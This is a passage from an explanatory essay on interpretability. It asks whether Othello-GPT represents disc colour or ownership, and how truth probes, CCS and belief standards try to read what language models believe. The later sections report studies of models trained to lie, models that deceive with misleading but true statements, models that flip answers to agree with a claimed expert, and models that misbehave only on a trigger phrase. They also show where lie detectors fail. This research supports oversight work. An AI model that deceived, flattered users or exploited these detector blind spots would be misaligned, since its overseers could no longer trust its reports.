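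Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation, which leaves nothing to dispute. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. The table lists five possible requirements for representation, roughly from weakest to strongest, and gives separate verdicts for D4's colour and its ownership ("mine" again refers to the player about to move).

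| Requirement | "D4 is black" | "D4 is mine" |
|---|---|---|
| Some probe can compute it from the activations | Met | Met |
| It is cheap to read off | Depends on the standard | Met |
| The network uses it | Met in a loose sense | Met |
| The network can be wrong about it | Met, through errors about ownership or turn | Met |
| Training gave some state the function of tracking it | Probably not met | Probably met |

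### Information and the cost of reading it

In its weakest sense, "the model represents the colour of D4" means that someone can compute the colour from the activations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, says that activations carry information about a property if a probe can predict the property well on new inputs. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains when the activations are known, so a good probe shows that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information about it.

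Suppose D4 is black half of the time, so the initial uncertainty about its colour is 1 bit. If a two-layer probe always gives one colour a probability of 98 percent and is right 98 percent of the time, its average loss is 0.14 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.86 bits about the colour. In this sense the model represents that D4 is black, but so does the list of moves. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

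Harding adds that a single activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. Suppose the activation holds +1 for D4's ownership and +1 for the turn. One probe decodes these numbers as "black" and another as "mine", and both are right. That position's activation alone therefore can't support "Othello-GPT represents that D4 is black" over "Othello-GPT represents that D4 is mine". The evidence has to come from how activations vary across many positions.

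A stronger requirement is that the information be explicit. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) counted information as explicit if a system can extract it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the amount of material. A list of moves determines the board but doesn't make it explicit, because a program that replays the game needs more steps for a longer list. A linear probe for ownership always needs the same 512 multiplications.

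But a two-layer probe for colour also takes a fixed number of steps, so by the constant-time standard "D4 is black" is as explicit as "D4 is mine". Only a stricter standard separates them, such as requiring that a single weighted sum of the activations be enough to compute the answer. One reason to choose this standard is that each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum before its non-linear step. By this standard, the activations make ownership explicit but not colour.

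### Use

Harding's second criterion is that the system uses the information about a property to perform its task. To test this, a researcher would remove that information from an activation, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether performance falls. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe less certain. She suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both conditions as open to revision.

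This test is hard to apply to colour. If only linear probes count, no probe successfully decodes colour, so the edit has no probe to make less certain. If two-layer probes count too, the edit can't erase colour and leave everything else unchanged. Colour is the product of ownership and turn, so anyone who can still decode those two can also decode colour, and erasing it means damaging the record of at least one of them. For the same reason, a researcher can't erase ownership while keeping colour and turn.

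Whether the network uses colour therefore depends on what "use" means. When Li and colleagues edited a disc's colour, the predicted moves changed to match. If that is enough, the network uses colour. If use requires a later component to take colour as its input, there is no evidence that any does, and the neurons that researchers have examined respond to ownership.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature:

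1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, which means behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

The last two conditions exclude a lot. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing related to ink, so for that owner the map represents streets and not ink. The colour of the disc on D4 is more relevant to Othello-GPT than the ink is to the map's owner, because if the turn is fixed, changing the colour can change which moves are legal. But Othello-GPT's output depends on colour only in relation to whose turn it is, whereas the output of a network that had to announce whether black was ahead would depend on colour regardless of the turn.

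Yetman uses this account to argue that some language models do more than look up memorised answers. As evidence, Yetman cites Othello-GPT, which made legal moves in games that began with an opening missing from its training data. The argument supports the claim that such models have representations, but Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

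### Error and function

According to Harding's third criterion, a state that represents a property must be able to misrepresent it. Her example is BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires a state that normally occurs when BERT processes a verb but can also occur, mistakenly, when it processes a noun. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

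Othello-GPT can make errors of this kind. One neuron that Lin and colleagues described marks discs as "theirs" by a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct its mistakes. If the network represents D4 as "theirs" when it is "mine", but correctly represents whose turn it is, it also gets D4's colour wrong.

Saying that a network's representation is wrong presupposes a standard for what it is supposed to track. Nanda and colleagues labeled Othello discs by counting moves, so that black discs are "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs are "mine" at even-numbered ones. These labels match the player about to move only as long as nobody passes. Suppose the network's ownership direction kept alternating after a pass. It would then be wrong about every disc if it is supposed to track which discs belong to the player about to move, but right about every disc if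 it is supposed to track which belong to the player whose turn it would be under strict alternation.

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion altogether. A driver who stays on Toronto's highways can navigate as well with a map that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map. A perfect map can also lead to consistent failure if its user lines up the compass the wrong way round. So success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy, which is a good reason not to infer misrepresentation directly from failure. But Yetman's examples don't remove the need for a standard of correctness, because the highway map is still wrong about the side streets, and Harding already allows that an incorrect state may do no harm.

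The philosopher Nicholas Shea gets that standard from a system's history. As Harding summarises his 2018 account, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property and this helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. In Othello-GPT, training stabilised the prediction of legal moves. After a pass, the legal moves depend on who actually moves next, so a state that kept alternating between the players would be in error.

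Shea's account also favours ownership over colour. The useful fact about D4 is who owns it, because a move is legal when a line of the opponent's discs ends in one of the player's own. Over both players' turns, the value along D4's ownership direction has almost no correlation with D4's colour, so a correlation with colour can't explain why that value is useful. "Othello-GPT represents that D4 is black" is therefore probably false in this sense. It would be true if some component combined ownership with turn, which together determine the colour, and later layers relied on the result.

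Harding points out that the relevant task is harder to identify for most language models, because they are trained in several stages with different objectives. She avoids the problem by making every claim relative to a task the researcher names. Yetman thinks this makes the claims too narrow, because a map of Toronto should help explain all of its owner's journeys, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

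Frances Egan, another philosopher of cognitive science, doubts that there is a single fact about what a state represents. In her view, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Everyday content such as "edge" or "face" is partly a gloss the theorist adds to explain how computing that function helps with a task. For Othello-GPT, the theory itself would describe vectors and weights. "D4 is black" could be the better gloss for a spectator following one game, and "D4 is mine" for a researcher explaining a neuron. Either gloss still has to fit the positions in which the state occurs.

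### Distance and its square

If more than one description fits, it is natural to ask which is the network's own. One test case is the neuron in Nanda and colleagues' imaginary gravity network, which holds the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravitation seems to make the square the natural quantity, and the neuron a linear record of it:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / d²

But the force is proportional to 1/d², so the same reasoning would make 1/d² the natural quantity, and the neuron would represent it non-linearly. If the network represented the logarithm of the distance, the choice between d and d² wouldn't matter, because log d² is 2 log d. So the form of the law doesn't determine which quantity is the natural one.

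Distance and its square are also more closely related than colour and ownership, where a linear probe for the wrong one is hardly better than guessing. For distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the neuron holds 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The best linear probe for distance would turn these into about 1.4, 1.9, 2.7, 3.8 and 5.2, which accounts for 96 percent of the variation. A probe for whether the objects are more than 3 apart would make no mistakes, since it only has to check whether the neuron's value is above 9. A researcher who chose distance instead of its square might therefore never notice a problem.

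The example also assumes that the network computes the force by Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same procedure found the right law every time for a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. There is no sign that the transformer has a single law of gravity, so it makes little sense to ask whether distance or its square is the natural variable in that law.

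### Black, mine and grue

A disc is "mine" if it is black on black's turn or white on white's, and it is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's. Someone who learned "mine" and "theirs" first would find "black" the complicated concept, because defining it requires referring to the turn.

A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman has the same structure. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and people examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they did not. "Bleen" is the reverse. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", though the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Mentioning a date doesn't disqualify "grue", because a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green"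 as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

A researcher who probed Othello-GPT only on black's turns would face this problem. "This direction tracks black discs" and "this direction tracks the mover's discs" would fit the data equally well but differ on white's turns. The researcher could examine white's turns now, whereas nobody can examine emeralds from the future. Nanda's first experiment settled the matter by testing the probe on white's turns.

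Goodman answered the puzzle by arguing that people should prefer words with a longer record of use in past predictions. That rule favours "green" over "grue", but it would also have favoured "black" over "mine", since people have described Othello boards in black and white for as long as they have played the game. How long people have used a label is a poor guide to what a network represents if the network learned from other material.

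### Ways to break the tie

The most direct evidence that the model represents ownership rather than colour is the information its later layers use. A neuron that activates for "D4 is mine" on both players' turns is using ownership, and describing it in terms of colour would require a separate clause for each player. The attention heads that use only the current player's moves, or only the opponent's, are further evidence for ownership.

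This evidence helps only when the later component ignores the turn. Let ownership m be +1 when the disc is "mine" and −1 otherwise, and let turn t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(m + t − 1) is active only when the disc is "mine" and black is about to move. These are exactly the cases in which the disc is black and black is about to move, so both descriptions fit the neuron equally well.

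The symmetry of a game's rules is a good reason to try relative labels, which mark ownership rather than colour, but it doesn't show what a network learned in training. Nanda and colleagues remark in a footnote that relative labels are "perfectly 'sensible'" in hindsight because Othello treats both players alike. Yet the network that Brodjian and colleagues trained on neighbouring moves without captures may well record colour, although the rules of that version are just as symmetrical.

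One could also prefer the shorter description, but which is shorter depends on the task. For choosing moves, it is ownership. Othello has 960 patterns of "mine" and "theirs" that can make a move legal, leaving out the 76 for the centre squares, which are never empty. In black and white, each pattern would need one version for black's turns and one for white's, or 1,920 in all. Updating the board is simpler in black and white. If there are 30 discs and a player captures two of them, only those two change colour, but the other 28 change ownership labels because the turn passes to the other player.

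Geiger and colleagues argue that brevity matters because both people and neural networks tend to favour compact solutions when they learn. Length still depends on the vocabulary, as "grue" shows, but for a neural network one can at least measure length in the network's own operations. A single neuron can detect a pattern of ownership on any turn. Othello-GPT also has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, so the advantage of colour is of little use to it.

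Generalisation is the most demanding test, because a description can clearly fail it. Geiger and colleagues expect variables "native to how the system works" to generalise better than foreign ones. The ownership direction passes for Othello-GPT, since it works on both players' turns and on boards that no legal game could produce. But the test depends on how varied the new inputs are, and a description in terms of colour would also pass if black were to move in every position tested.

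### Do models group boards by their legal moves?

Geiger and colleagues would also like a description to predict what a system does after further training. Vafa and colleagues tested this for Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves. They recorded its predictions for other sequences, and repeated the process with 100 sets of labels. A network that uses the board to learn new tasks should give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board. For sequences that lead to different boards, its predictions should agree no more often than they would by chance.

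A network might appear to use the board when it only detects that two sequences contain the same moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose one board position that players can reach by playing ten moves in any of 210 orders, and used these openings and their shorter beginnings.

The test can't show whether a model represents discs as black and white or as mine and theirs. Every move adds one disc, so as long as nobody passes, the number of discs on the board determines whose turn it is. Two sequences therefore lead to the same board in black and white exactly when they lead to the same board in mine and theirs. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage over probes, whose results depend on which of two equivalent labellings the researcher chose.

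The table gives their results for five types of network already trained to predict moves. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last two columns split the pairs of different boards by whether the two boards allow the same next moves.

| Network | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
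|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Each network's most probable move was legal more than 99 percent of the time, but none came close to a perfect score here. Learning to predict moves didn't help the transformer. A copy without that training scored 0.71 for treating the same board alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart.

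All five networks were worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves than boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to group boards by which moves a player can make next. They also trained a network to reconstruct the board, and found that its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

The scores don't support the stronger claim that networks group boards only by their legal moves. If networks did this, the scores for boards with the same legal moves would be near zero, not around 0.5. Grouping by legal moves also explains little of the overall failure, because most of the confusion was between boards with different legal moves. The scores for all different boards are almost identical to the scores for boards with different legal moves, which implies that at most about 1 percent of the pairs had the same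 legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, so some of the gap between the last two columns may come from that resemblance.

These results don't contradict the earlier evidence from probes and edits. If Othello-GPT recorded only the set of legal moves, linear probes couldn't identify the owner of nearly every disc, including those that make no difference to the next move. Learning a random label for each whole board is also an unusual task. Recording each square separately would help a network more with tasks in which similar boards have similar answers. Vafa and colleagues tried some of these as well. When the task was to say whether the board had more black or white discs, the transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training. Learning to predict moves had clearly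 given it useful information about the board, in this case about colour.

### What a representation entitles us to expect

A system can use a representation well without being able to learn new ones. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Yiling Wu, 2026) illustrates this with two systems that hold the same map of six places and use the same method to find routes. They give the same answer to every question about the map, including new ones. Both systems then receive reports about a different environment, covering all 15 possible connections between its six places. One builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old one. Tests of their skill with the first map, however thorough, could not have revealed this difference.

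Wu therefore separates achievements that people tend to confuse, including applying a structure, acquiring a new one from a full description, acquiring one from examples, and retaining it afterwards. Evidence for any one of these can support claims about untested cases of that achievement. For example, if researchers know how a route-finding method works and have shown that it is correct, they can trust it on routes they never tried. A claim about a different achievement requires further evidence.

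Wu applies this to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work supports the view that "LLMs build world models". The edits support the claim that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and applies it to predict moves. They don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, or choose which examples to look at. The network and its training procedure together produced the representation, but the network that people later study no longer has that procedure. The edits tested whether Othello-GPT applies its representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues tested whether similar networks rely on the board when they learn something else, and a network that passes the first test can still do poorly on this one.

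### Whose description is it?

Some researchers hold that whether a concept is natural depends on the observer. Nanda and colleagues lean toward this view when they warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and Egan's view of content also tends to support it. The case for it is strongest when two descriptions lead to the same predictions. For example, edits to Othello-GPT's board worked both with 192 separate directions and with the more compact description by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, and nothing in the network makes one description more correct than the other.

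Others hold that a network has a privileged set of features, which researchers can discover or miss. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders makes most sense on this assumption, since it aims to find the features without anyone choosing labels. Separately trained networks often learn similar features, as Hazineh and colleagues and Yuan and Søgaard found for Othello, and this is some evidence for the view. But the Othello networks all had the same task and similar data, so the similarity may show only that the task favours certain features.

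Geiger and colleagues think that a good explanation depends on the goals and background knowledge of the people who want it, but also that some variables fit a system's workings better than others. Othello-GPT supports both claims. A researcher who looks for a concept that a weighted sum can detect on both players' turns will find "mine", whatever they would have preferred. Researchers cannot settle the choice between distance and its square this way until they specify how the rest of the network uses the number. So there is good evidence that some descriptions fit a network better than others for a given purpose, but much less evidence that one list of features is right for every purpose.

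## Looking for what a model believes

A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system is lying needs to know whether the model treats a given statement as true or false. They can't substitute a different label because it is easier to read from the model's activations. Researchers have tried to answer this question with truth probes, which they train on activations recorded while a model processes true and false statements.

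Early truth probes did well on plain statements but poorly on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes by Azaria and Mitchell, using the language model LLaMA 30b and plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly, although their training data included none. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to no more than 60 percent.

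### Truth, negation and a familiar piece of algebra

Let truth τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their product τp is +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, whether the statement affirms or denies it.

| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | Match τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
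| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For a probe trained on only the first two statements, truth and match are the same label. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that a model might represent something like match, which they called "close association", because it is useful for predicting text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of affirmative statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in".

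Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wrote this down as a formula for the activation a, where μ is the average activation for the topic:

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

True statements, whether affirmative or negated, lie further along the general truth direction, t_G, than false ones. Along t_P, the order is the same for affirmative statements but reversed for negated ones.

Suppose the two directions are at right angles and have squared lengths G and P. Someone who trains a probe only on affirmative statements, by taking the difference between the average true and the average false activation, gets weights proportional to t_G + t_P. Once μ is subtracted, the probe's output is proportional to

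τ(G + pP)

The probe's output is τ(G + P) for affirmative statements, which always has the right sign, and τ(G − P) for negated ones. The probe therefore classifies every negated statement correctly if G is larger than P and incorrectly if P is larger. If the two are equal, the output is zero for every negated statement, so the probe can't distinguish true ones from false ones.

All three cases seem to occur within a single model. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction and their negations separate in the opposite direction. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and line up in still later ones. According to the formula, the cosine of the angle between them is (G − P)/(G + P), which rises from −1 through 0 to 1 as t_G replaces t_P.

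In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 percent. With these values for P and G, the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will reverse on negated ones, and in layers 4 to 10 the probes almost always did. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each direction accounted for about 33 percent. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than its final form.

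The signs of truth, polarity and match are each the product of the other two, as with colour, turn and ownership in Othello. A truth probe trained on affirmative statements can give reversed answers on negated ones, just as Nanda's probe for black's turns did on white's.

Othello-GPT and Llama-2 seem to differ in which variables they represent as directions. Othello-GPT seems to lack a direction for colour, so training a linear probe on both players' turns doesn't help it tell black from white. In Llama-2, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three orthogonal directions, one each for truth, match and polarity. A linear truth probe can therefore succeed if its training data includes both affirmative and negated statements, so researchers had to change the data but not the label.

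The early layers are more like Othello, because match is prominent there and truth is weak. But if a researcher copied the Othello solution and relabelled the statements by match, the resulting lie detector would score very well and still be useless, because it would treat "Paris is not in France" as true.

With balanced training data, Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 94 percent accurate on topics it had not seen, about the same as an ordinary linear probe. It did better than the probe on role-playing scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B had a reason to lie, such as playing an estate agent selling a house with termites. In these scenarios, it correctly classified 95 percent of 104 clear lies and honest replies, compared with 79 percent for the probe.

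### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies report the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. Scores are close to perfect on simple, carefully written statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports 0.989 for a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Even leaving aside cues in the wording, it is unclear how far such probes generalize.

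In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues (2025) suspected that failures on negation had more to do with the model than with the probe, and compared models of increasing capability. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes carried over well to logical variations of a statement and less well to question-answering tests.

Poulis and colleagues tested the limits of truth probes. Probes trained on simple facts handled negations and statements joined by "and", but not statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular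 to the original.

Changing the labels a probe is trained on can remove some misleading cues. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) had models answer quiz questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. They trained probes to predict whether the added word was right. Every answer appeared with both words, so its length or style could not reveal the label. Small non-linear probes trained on one set of questions scored 0.57 to 0.74 on two others, and beat conventional probes, which predict whether the answer itself is correct, in five of six comparisons. The conventional probes also read a different position in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

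Bhandari and colleagues also found that non-linear probes usually beat linear ones, and concluded that a single direction misses part of the model's record of correctness. But their label is the product of two others, the correctness of the answer and the added word. If a model has no direction for that product, some of the non-linear probes' advantage may come from the choice of label, as it did with colour in Othello.

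Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as the lies because true statements broke the user's expectation.

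Scores on the second test depend heavily on the label, since a probe that tracked plain truth would score close to 0 and one that tracked agreement with the user's expectation would score close to 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently. When Ying and colleagues trained a single linear probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one, so some direction fits all of these labels, but training on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it.

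In all of these tests, researchers know or assume what the model takes to be true. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made this assumption easier to check by training 13 models to lie and confirming their hidden beliefs in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. When a prompt had asked for the lies, four detectors tested across 31 models worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 models trained to lie, both activation probes performed much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning was still 82 percent accurate, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

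Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### Searching without truth labels

Labelled data limits truth probes to statements whose truth the researcher already knows. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It uses pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a claim and its negation. The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces

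(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises hedging: probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. The formula does not include the right answer, yet accuracy was often above 80 percent. It was only 62.1 percent on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the design most chatbots now use.

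In the earlier table, truth changes sign between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" while match stays the same, so the CCS loss rules out match. But polarity also changes sign, so a probe that only detects "not" has almost no loss. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activation of each group, affirmative and negated, before training.

When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b using simple facts, the subtraction didn't help. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

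Better preprocessing might fix that, but many other probes would also reach zero loss. A probe could use any yes-or-no property of the pair as a whole, such as whether the city's name has more than six letters. It could answer "true" to the affirmative statement when the name is long and to the negated one when it is short. Its two answers would always be opposite and confident, so its loss would be zero. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label one statement in each pair as true. All have zero loss, but only two match the truth or its exact reverse.

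In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS constraints in this way. A linear probe can't reach all of these solutions, because it can only find features that the activations encode along a direction. In practice it tends to find the most prominent one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that, once the difference in wording is removed, the next most prominent feature is knowledge.

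Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that stricter logical requirements would solve the problem. One of their examples is the property "true and commonly believed", since the probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property also add up to 1. This property would fail the CCS test on a true but obscure statement, because neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. But "most people believe this" would pass wherever most people have an opinion, and "Anna believes this" would pass wherever Anna has one.

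### What would make it a belief

In the usual philosophical sense, believing a proposition means taking it to be true in a way that can guide what one infers and does. Some critics hold that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

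Deciding whether a model believes something requires a standard for what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like. Each criterion depends on the researcher's choices in a different way.

| Criterion | What the state must do | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|
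| Accuracy | Be right about things the model is in a position to know | A list of such things, with their truth values |
| Coherence | Give verdicts that fit together logically | Which statements are negations or combinations of others |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | A division into subjects |
| Use | Affect what the model does | An edit, and a prediction of its effect |

A probe's accuracy depends most directly on the labels, because the probe learns to predict the labels even when they are wrong. The training data in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier study included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If a dataset labels such statements "true", a probe for what people commonly believe will score higher than a probe for the truth.

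Accuracy also doesn't show whose belief has been found. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

A researcher can test whether a state's probabilities are coherent without knowing which statements are true. For example, if a state gives two statements a probability of 0.8 each, it must give their conjunction a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. But the researcher still chooses the statements and decides how they are logically related, and the failures of CCS show that many unwanted properties can pass at least the simplest coherence test.

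Whether a state is uniform depends on how the researcher divides the data. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative statements about cities carried over to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated statements. That direction would pass a test of uniformity across topics but fail one across affirmative and negated statements.

Use seems to depend least on labels, because the model's own output decides the result. Marks and Tegmark tested it by adding truth directions to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B and checking whether the model then classified a false translation as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement like a true one. A direction computed from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.85, while one from an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data scored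 0.33, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. A poor result for use may therefore reflect the method of finding the direction.

The criteria can also favour different states. When Ying and colleagues edited activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but editing along the direction shared by all kinds made it perform slightly worse. The model therefore appeared to use the specific directions rather than the shared one, which was the most uniform candidate.

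Some cases may have no clear answer under any of these criteria. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically, which would involve beliefs about them, or it might have something closer to a conditioned reflex. Smith and Chughtai think the facts about current models may not determine which description is right. A researcher who labels these examples "deceptive" to train a probe is assuming the first.

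The philosopher David Chalmers has a more ambitious goal than finding a single truth direction. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes "thought logging", a system that would use the facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the AI's propositional attitudes over time, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. Extended versions would also record the reasons for each attitude or the mechanism behind it.

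A thought log has to be written in some vocabulary. For Othello-GPT, one log could say "D4 is black" and another "D4 is mine". After a move that leaves D4 alone, the first log would have no new entry for that square, while the second would record "D4 is yours", because the turn has passed to the other player. Both logs could be accurate about the board but give quite different accounts of what the network was tracking. Chalmers's proposal therefore still requires a choice of labels, but it makes that choice part of the output, where other people can see it.

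### Belief states and the beliefs of characters

Researchers also use "belief" for a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process. Suppose a source has three hidden states, which produce the letter A with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An observer who initially considers the states equally likely and then sees an A should assign them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the source stays in the same state and produces another A, the probabilities become about 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and when the source can switch between states, the points that an ideal observer visits can form a fractal.

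Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on the output of such sources. They calculated the ideal observer's probabilities after every sequence and looked for a linear map from the residual stream to those probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal closely.

Here, anyone who knows the source can calculate the labels from theory. They still have to choose whether to write the distribution as probabilities or as log-odds. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so a network that represents one linearly does not represent the other linearly. The method is hard to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. A belief state in this sense summarizes whatever helps to predict the next symbol, which need not include a judgment about whether any particular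 statement is true.

A model may also represent what someone else believes. Suppose that in a story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and Ben secretly moves them to a bag. To predict where Anna will look, a model must track her false belief as well as the keys' real location. A probe trained on stories in which everyone is well informed can't distinguish the characters' beliefs from the truth, because the two never differ in those stories. CCS doesn't help, since Anna's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the truth is. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same difficulty about separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

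### Translating a model's concepts into ours

In the cases so far, the researcher knew what to ask about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, considers a model whose concepts differ from ours. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor, which works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owners want to add a reporter, which would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

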